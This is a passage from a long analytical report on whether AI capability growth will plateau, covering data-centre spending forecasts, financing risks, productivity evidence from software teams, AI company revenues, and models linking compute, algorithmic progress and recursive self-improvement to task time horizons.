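| TrendForce | nine cloud companies | up 60%, to over $1.5 trillion | |
| JPMorgan | all AI-related capex | nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | roughly flat |
| Morgan Stanley | cloud companies | | up 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | down about 10% |

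The forecasts for 2027 range from 25% growth to nearly 100%, partly because they cover different companies, so the exact figures for 2028 deserve little trust. But all three 2028 forecasts point to a sharp slowdown. There are early signs of caution in China, where Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres.

Longer-term forecasts are also far below the 77% trend. The rating agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion in total from 2025 to 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). On the 77% trend, four companies would spend about $16 trillion in those years. S&P's total is consistent with growth of about 25% to 30% a year after 2026.

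Forecasts like these have been too low before. The four companies' own plans for 2026 rose by about $90 billion between January and October. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. JPMorgan now expects the industry to spend the same amount on data centres between 2027 and 2031.

### Computing power on a flat budget

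The "plateau" in Bloomberg's headline refers to spending. JPMorgan forecasts $7 trillion over five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. Its forecast for 2027 alone is also $1.4 trillion, so it expects almost no growth after that. The money would still pay for 151 gigawatts of new data centres, or about 30 gigawatts a year, so total computing power would keep growing even if annual spending stayed flat.

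Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys also grows 1.5-fold a year, or about 11-fold in six years. The table applies this growth rate to four possible paths for the companies' capex after 2026, assuming that they keep spending the same share on chips.

| Yearly change in capex | Capex in 2032 | Computing power bought in 2032 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +77% | $22 trillion | 350 |
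| +25% | $2.8 trillion | 43 |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 11 |
| −10% | $0.4 trillion | 6 |

Spending would have to fall by a third every year for yearly purchases of computing power to stop growing. Even then, the total in use would rise as long as companies bought more than they retired. Google expects its servers to last six years. If servers generally lasted that long and budgets stayed flat, the computing power in use would grow roughly 20-fold between 2026 and 2032.

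The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year. That is the long-term trend, but memory prices are currently working against it. If the gain were only 1.2-fold a year, a flat budget would buy three times as much computing power in 2032 as in 2026, rather than 11 times. New chips also have to do more work per unit of electricity, or the electricity supply would limit growth even with a flat budget. But a flat budget would ease some of the shortages by giving suppliers time to catch up with demand.

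### How a stall and a crash could feed each other

Spending might also fall suddenly. Companies are paying for data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and they are borrowing more and more of the money. Moody's expects six American companies to spend $800 billion in 2026, while they generated $644 billion after dividends in the 12 months to June, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Five of them had about $770 billion of debt in the middle of the year. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly do not count as debt, including $1 trillion in data-centre leases that have yet to begin.

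A stall in capability could set off a crash. If new models disappointed, investors would expect lower profits from AI. Share prices would fall and lenders would demand higher interest. Moody's thinks this would hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers most, because they depend heavily on outside money. They would cancel orders and chipmakers would lose sales, leaving less computing power for training and experiments. The next models might then disappoint too, which would confirm investors' doubts.

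Deals between chipmakers and AI companies could spread losses from one to the other. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes a deal in which Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with the support of Nvidia and two other chipmakers. If an AI company in such a deal ran into trouble, the chipmaker would lose both a customer and part of its investment.

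Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who led the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", with some unforeseen difficulty and no quick solution (quoted in Landymore). That "could be a real [financial] crash", he added, because many people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace. But he called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought AI was more likely to keep advancing.

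A crash could also come while models are still improving. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, wiping out about $500 billion in market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors worried about negative cash flow and about Google's search advertising, which AI may be undermining. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports a similar slowdown in Amazon's shops and advertising, the older businesses that help pay for its data centres. Together, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in value, but none cut its spending plans in response.

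Borrowing could become harder in any case. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of high-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and warns that debt markets are approaching capacity. It therefore expects the richest companies to provide much of the $2.9 trillion in equity the industry needs over five years, largely from their own cash flow. These companies could keep building through a moderate crash, so the loop is weaker than it would be if every developer depended on lenders.

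The technology analyst Benedict Evans considers the sums large but not impossible, and compares them with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry invests. The four companies already plan to invest more than that in 2026, so the comparison is less reassuring than when he made it.

Even a severe crash would leave the existing machines in place. Suppose the four companies increased capex by 50% in 2027 and then halved it in 2028. With the same 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chips, their total computing power would still grow by about 40% in 2028, after more than doubling in 2027. Bankrupt owners would sell their chips or rent them out cheaply, so surviving developers might find computing power easier to get. Computing power would plateau only if the crash lasted several years or stopped chipmakers from developing better chips.

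## Do productivity gains repay the investment?

Customers are paying AI companies enough to help finance another round of data centres, but few of those customers can show that AI has raised their own profits. If users stop paying more for AI, investors will stop buying more computing power, which could cause AI capability to plateau.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a technology like electricity or AI pays off only after firms have reorganised their work around it. During the reorganisation, staff spend time on new procedures and training. Official statistics count those hours as a cost but mostly ignore what the hours produce, so measured productivity dips before it rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

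Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work, and output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new methods lift output to $10.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises to 5% above its starting level. The redesign cost $2 million in lost output and adds $500,000 a year, so the firm needs four years of higher output to recover the cost.

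For the whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

error ≈ (c × growth of the hidden asset) − (i × growth of yearly spending on it)

Firms build up a stock of new methods and skills, an asset that official statistics leave out. At first, spending on this asset grows quickly while the asset earns little, so the statistics understate productivity growth. Once spending levels off, the asset keeps growing and the statistics overstate productivity growth. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, counting the hidden assets connected with computers and software, American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

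Electricity took about 40 years to noticeably raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only about half by 1920. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

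Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) summarises earlier research which found that computers raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions.

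However, a dip does not show that a rise will follow, because a technology that never pays off also begins with high costs and no measurable gain.

### How much faster programmers work

Programming is the best place to look for early gains, because AI is strong at it and software companies keep detailed records. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 40%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

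METR has not been able to repeat the measurement cleanly. It began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026), but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Some now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a weaker measure of their output. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up in the data METR did collect, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

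A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, for an average saving of 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 13%. METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but it cannot determine by how much.

He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have gone into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

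Not all of that increase came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. A stricter method, which compares AI users only with colleagues who had not started yet, gives an average gain of about 14%, barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers think this method understates a gain that grows with use.

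Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the eventual gain came over months of practice. This fits the J-curve idea that benefits depend on learning, but the models also improved in those months and the researchers could not separate the two effects. The average gain was 12% in older parts of the code base and 44% in newer ones. The researchers treat the company as close to a best case because it let developers use as much AI as they liked.

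At that company, spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer a month in April 2026. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, that is about 5% of the cost of employing one, so even a 14% gain would pay for the tool, provided the extra pull requests are worth as much as the earlier ones. None of the researchers' checks measured what the added code was worth.

### Where the extra output gets stuck

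Faster coding creates more work for reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

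Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processor cores can speed up a program, gives a way to understand the first drop. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, the whole job becomes

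1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30

times faster, a gain of 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless testing, design and the rest of the job sped up too. The 36% is simply the share that makes the two results fit together, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring it.

Automation can remove some of these bottlenecks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though this measure is coarse and could miss gradual damage to the code. The lack of extra downloads is harder to fix, because writing software faster does not give people more time or money to spend on it.

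Companies report a similar gap between adopting AI and profiting from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The gains at those firms could have grown a great deal without changing that share, but many of the firms that adopted agents in the past year have evidently not yet profited from them.

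Savings on staff are still mostly a forecast. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, found that a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change.

### What customers pay AI companies

AI companies can prosper before their customers do, because customers pay for AI while still reorganising. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. The table uses figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Auditors normally check the annual figures in such a filing but not the half-year ones, so the last row is probably unaudited.

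| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | $0.04 |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion. But $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

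More recent figures are unaudited run rates, which scale a recent month's or quarter's sales up to a full year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites a run rate of $81 billion for Anthropic in October, up from $9 billion in January. OpenAI's run rate was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion.

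Most of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. Those who were paying in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, according to the filing. New customers are arriving more slowly. Among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic has barely risen since July, and the share paying OpenAI has been flat since mid-2025. Anthropic's revenue also grew much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, though Understanding AI suggests some Anthropic customers may have switched to OpenAI.

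Customers' spending on AI can grow much faster than the output they get from it. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on the main AI tool grew about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The company could afford this because it started from only $42 per developer a month, but a second 20-fold increase would cost more than employing the developers.

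The source of the money is another reason for caution. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that businesses' yearly spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $176.8 billion by September 2026, according to the Russian site ixbt.com in *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026). New budgets supplied 55% of the increase and existing software budgets 22%. Most customers are thus adding AI to their costs and have not yet found savings to pay for it. Firms also do this early in a J-curve, but they can cut a new budget quickly if the gains don't appear.

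### Whether the returns can come in time

Understanding AI argues that the case for a bubble has weakened, because AI revenue has grown faster than investment. It cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that revenue across the AI industry reached a run rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier.

As a rough estimate, if data centre equipment lasts six years and investors want a return of 10% a year, every $100 billion of investment has to earn about $23 billion a year after running costs. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have invested about $1.1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 together, so they would need to earn about $260 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, AI sales would have to reach about $520 billion, or 1.5 times the October run rate. Another $1 trillion of investment in 2027 would raise the required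 sales to about $980 billion, or 2.8 times the October rate.

At the past year's growth rate, AI sales would pass the higher target in about nine months. At 2% a month, they would take more than four years, by which time the equipment from 2025 would be nearly due for replacement. The target is too high to the extent that buildings last longer than six years and some of the equipment serves other businesses. But the $345 billion may count some money twice, for example when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays a cloud company.

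Exponential View calculates that Anthropic has an easier target, because growth of about 2% a month through 2030 would cover its costs. Much depends on how much the company has committed to buy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion of commitments, while Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The lower figure equals more than five years of revenue at the October rate.

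Stanford's AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said in its November 2026 report that AI "is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Quartz reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly estimates AI's contribution to productivity at just 0.01 percentage points.

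The macroeconomic evidence is weaker than it seems, because AI spending is still small compared with the world economy. If businesses gained $1.50 for every dollar of the $176.8 billion that Menlo Ventures counts, their net gain would be $88 billion, or 0.07% of world output. Economists could hardly detect a gain that small, even though the businesses would be earning a 50% return. The panel's point about companies' returns is harder to dismiss, because McKinsey's survey asked companies directly and most reported no effect on earnings.

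Returns on AI are often expected to lag investment, as they did with electricity and computers. The length of the lag matters more for AI because its chips need replacing sooner than electric motors did. A motor installed in 1900 could still be running when factories had finally reorganised around it. If AI chips last about six years, those bought in 2026 will need replacing by about 2032, and with a lag of 20 years, investors would have to replace them three times before the gains arrived. AI revenue has come much faster than that, but so far it reflects what customers are willing to spend on AI rather than what they have earned from it.

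Better models could shorten the lag. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each dollar spent on AI research has been producing smaller gains in capability, according to Noahpinion's *Roundup #91*. Others reply that usefulness can jump when capability passes a threshold. If a model gets one invoice in ten wrong, someone still has to check them all, but if it gets one in 10,000 wrong, spot checks may be enough. A modest improvement in the model could then save most of the labour.

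Investors have become less patient. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Anthropic is better protected, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but that is less than a third of the lower estimate of its commitments.

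## If computing power grows more slowly, how much does capability slow?

If the growth of computing power halved, AI's time horizon would also grow about half as fast, according to the most explicit model of the question. Computing power will probably grow more slowly by the early 2030s because of longer construction times and limits on spending. The effect on capability depends mainly on whether algorithms can keep improving as that growth slows, and researchers disagree about that.

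### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025 METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate, and so did the compute that OpenAI used for training runs and experiments. Two equations connect them. The first is:

Y = F(A · C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

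growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much larger experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. If E stayed the same, A^β would keep rising and progress would slow. Progress is steady only when E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

If λ/β is 1, for example, and compute for experiments grows fourfold a year, algorithms also improve fourfold a year. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, algorithmic progress also slows to twofold a year, after a lag that Whitfill and his co-authors measure in months.

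The last step combines the equations. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, both grow at the same rate g, and:

growth rate of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too, which makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

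The equations leave out researchers, so they assume that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute. Adding human researchers changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Two model families and a forecast

The theory implies that models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

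However, the line flattened for the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had little data for its size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%, but a curve with diminishing returns reached 97%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI then completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because the time horizon at that reliability starts out shorter and has further to grow when compute slows. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. With the curved fit, which allows for them, AI reaches one-week tasks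 at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

Progress in 2026 has been faster than these dates imply. On the simple trend, AI reaches a one-week horizon about 14 months before a one-month horizon, which means around 2028. The two-year delay would have moved that to about 2030. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a one-week horizon in September 2026.

Most of that miss comes from the old seven-month doubling time, since most of the projected slowdown in compute is still to come. But it also counts against the idea that capability slows in strict proportion to compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, but something other than larger training runs was evidently helping.

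### How fast algorithms improve

In 2024, Anson Ho and a different group of co-authors used language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Whitfill and colleagues get a factor of 3.5 by subtracting the growth in compute from the growth in effective compute that their theory implies.

Ho and colleagues, in their paper on stitching benchmarks together, found sixfold. They fitted this line:

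C = k · log(F) + b

C is now capability, F is training compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The slope k averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The slope is the least reliable input to this estimate. Using Llama 3.1's slope of only 0.12 attributes less of the past gains to compute and more to algorithms, which raises the estimate to 20-fold.

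Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 points a year with compute growth included. By their conversion, a rise of 0.3 points a year would triple time horizons every year. The estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability scores. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for individual scores range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, so the exact figures are unreliable.

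Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier because, as MIRI points out, a follower can train on a stronger model's output and already knows that the goal is achievable. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so a forecast of the best models should not use the 16-fold or 60-fold figure.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | pre-training |
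| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | capability across many tests |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 | catching up with earlier models |

Experiments that isolate particular improvements give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models from scratch, combining published training recipes and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Switching both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year.

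*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a writer who says they have no experience training language models, reaches a similar view. It estimates that the core learning method has improved by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, it uses the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. One possible breakdown of that 600-fold drop is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, these gains amount to about a twofold improvement each year.

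### Progress that needs scale

Some improvements give a larger gain when the compute budget is large than when it is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, when they tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 paper reported for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. The total stayed below 100-fold even after they added other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested.

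The gap shrank when Gundlach and colleagues looked at larger budgets. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance both had to reach. When they extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to the first transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data gave another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

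A steady yearly gain in efficiency can partly reflect growing compute and the choice of baseline. A series of modern transformers trained with ever more compute seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against LSTMs, even if nobody invents anything new. The same series shows a constant twofold advantage over a plain transformer, with no yearly progress. If the compute of leading models grew 1.4-fold a year instead of the historical 4.1-fold, the apparent yearly gain over LSTMs would fall from 63% to about 12% under the same power law.

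If compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress could also slow in two ways. First, researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments and make fewer discoveries, as Whitfill and colleagues' equations describe. Second, existing discoveries would yield smaller gains because developers could not use them at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that works only at scale may look unpromising in a small test, so researchers could miss it.

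Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, though, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the latest gains more easily than scale does. Patel and Han's small experiments support that, since better data helped even with very little compute. But most of their datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. If compute grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, but less than proportionally, at least while developers can still improve their data.

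### A slowdown in numbers

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and slows to 1.4-fold, roughly what chip improvements alone would provide on a flat budget. Algorithms had been adding threefold a year, so effective compute used to grow 15-fold. The time needed to make what used to be a year's progress is:

years = ln(15) / ln(new yearly growth of effective compute)

If computing power grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and algorithmic progress still contributes 3-fold, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year. Progress that would have taken one year at the former rates then takes 1.9 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computing power, both logarithmic growth rates fall to ln(1.4)/ln(5), or 21%, of their former values. Algorithms then contribute 1.26-fold a year, and the same progress takes 4.8 years.

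The middle row of the table uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI, from their version with human researchers. If the number of research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate of algorithmic progress falls by about half.

| Algorithms | Their yearly gain | Time for a former year's progress | Doubling time, formerly 7 months | Growth of the horizon in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
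| Unaffected | 3-fold | 1.9 years | 13 months | 6.6-fold |
| Partly dependent on compute | 1.7-fold | 3.1 years | 21 months | 3.2-fold |
| Fully dependent on compute | 1.26-fold | 4.8 years | 33 months | 2.1-fold |

Capability slows in all three rows without reaching a plateau. The last row comes close, since a horizon that failed to double in three years would count as a plateau. If the horizon starts at one work week, after ten years it would reach about eleven years of work in the first row, one year in the middle row and three months in the last.

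Reliable performance would be delayed most. If the slowdown began now and algorithmic progress depended fully on compute, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by about 2032. It would not complete them 80% of the time until about 2038 to 2041, assuming GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours. These waits would shrink by almost half if doubling times started from today's four months or less instead of seven.

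The disputed rate of algorithmic progress matters here only to the extent that algorithms can improve without more compute. If slower compute growth doesn't affect algorithms, overall progress that used to take a year takes 1.5 years when algorithms improve tenfold a year and 2.6 years when they improve 1.57-fold. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute growth, the same overall progress takes 4.8 years whatever the rate, because compute and algorithms slow by the same factor. Better evidence on how much algorithmic progress depends on compute would therefore narrow the forecasts more than a better estimate of its rate.

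Whitfill and colleagues' equations can also produce a plateau if compute stops growing altogether. If compute is flat and β = 1, each doubling of algorithmic quality takes twice as long as the last. Algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would then become 6.5 times as good in five years and 12 times as good in ten. With an elasticity of 0.454, the horizon would grow 2.3-fold in the first five years and by only about a third in the next five. Compute would have to stay flat for years to have this effect, and because chips keep improving, companies would have to cut their spending every year to keep it flat.

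### Is 2030 a deadline?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that the inputs to AI can keep growing at their recent pace only until about 2030. He expected training runs costing around $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could afford. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and the next would cost trillions. Electricity and chip production would become hard to expand at around the same time. The research workforce would too, because new ideas get harder to find and a field cannot keep doubling its staff every few years.

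He concludes that there are two main possibilities. By roughly 2028 to 2032, either AI becomes good enough to help substantially with research and to pay for its own expansion, or progress slows considerably. He considers them about equally likely, though his estimate varies from day to day. If AI has not reached that point by then, he expects its chance of doing so in any given year to fall, because inputs will be growing more slowly.

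Recent growth cannot last, but a gradual slowdown would make 2030 much less of a deadline. As a rough test, Epoch AI's estimate of lengthening construction times implies that the value of OpenAI's computing power would grow about 13-fold between 2025 and 2030, and another fivefold by 2035. On a logarithmic scale, the second period would bring 63% as much growth as the first. If capability growth slows in proportion, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 11 months in the early 2030s. AI that narrowly missed Todd's threshold in 2030 could then reach it a year or two later.

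Todd expects progress to slow gradually rather than halt, and allows for outcomes between his two scenarios. But one of his illustrations overstates the slowdown. He estimates that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of 2.5. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 2.25-fold a year, and the leap would take about seven years. The longer figure fits only if effective compute itself grows by 50% a year.

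A sharper slowdown is more likely in training compute than in total compute. The largest training runs can keep using a growing share of the chip supply only until about 2031. If their growth then fell from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year, and experiments slowed to match, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 13 months under the proportional rule. Todd's dates fit that slowdown well, but AI could still cross his threshold in the years after it begins.

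## Can AI that does AI research carry progress past the walls?

AI is already speeding up AI research. At Anthropic, it has probably helped double the pace of progress since October 2025, according to the most detailed outside assessment so far. Faster research could make up for slower growth in computing power, since better algorithms need less of it to reach the same capability. But the speed-up will fade unless AI's contribution to research grows at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

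### When the loop sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill, whose model of compute slowdowns appears above, and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper for METR on the economics of this feedback. The paper is about whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without outside help.

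A small change to Whitfill's earlier equation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so research effort rises in proportion to the level of the software, A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Here λ measures the return to research effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

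| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 39 months | 15 years |
| 0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| +0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 4 weeks | 2.3 years |

At +0.3, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinitely good software after 32 months. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

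At −0.3, progress slows down, but AI researchers still help a great deal. In the last section's scenario, compute stops growing, β is 1 and algorithms start out improving threefold a year. Without AI researchers, algorithms become 12 times as good in ten years and the time horizon triples. With AI researchers and λ = 0.7, algorithms become about 130 times as good and the horizon grows ninefold. But the horizon only about doubles in the second five years. That is slow enough to count as a plateau, so a weak loop can delay one without preventing it.

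### The limit set by experiments

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A common way to include this is to give labour L and experiment compute E equal weight:

research effort = L^½ · E^½

If AI labour doubles and experiment compute stays the same, research effort rises only 1.4-fold. The exponent in the growth equation falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With λ = 1.3 and β = 1, it falls from +0.3, which would have produced runaway growth, to −0.35, and each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the last. To sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, the loop would need λ to be more than twice β.

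This may overstate the limit, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. But some methods show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so a small test can miss it. AI systems that do research also run on chips that developers could otherwise use for experiments.

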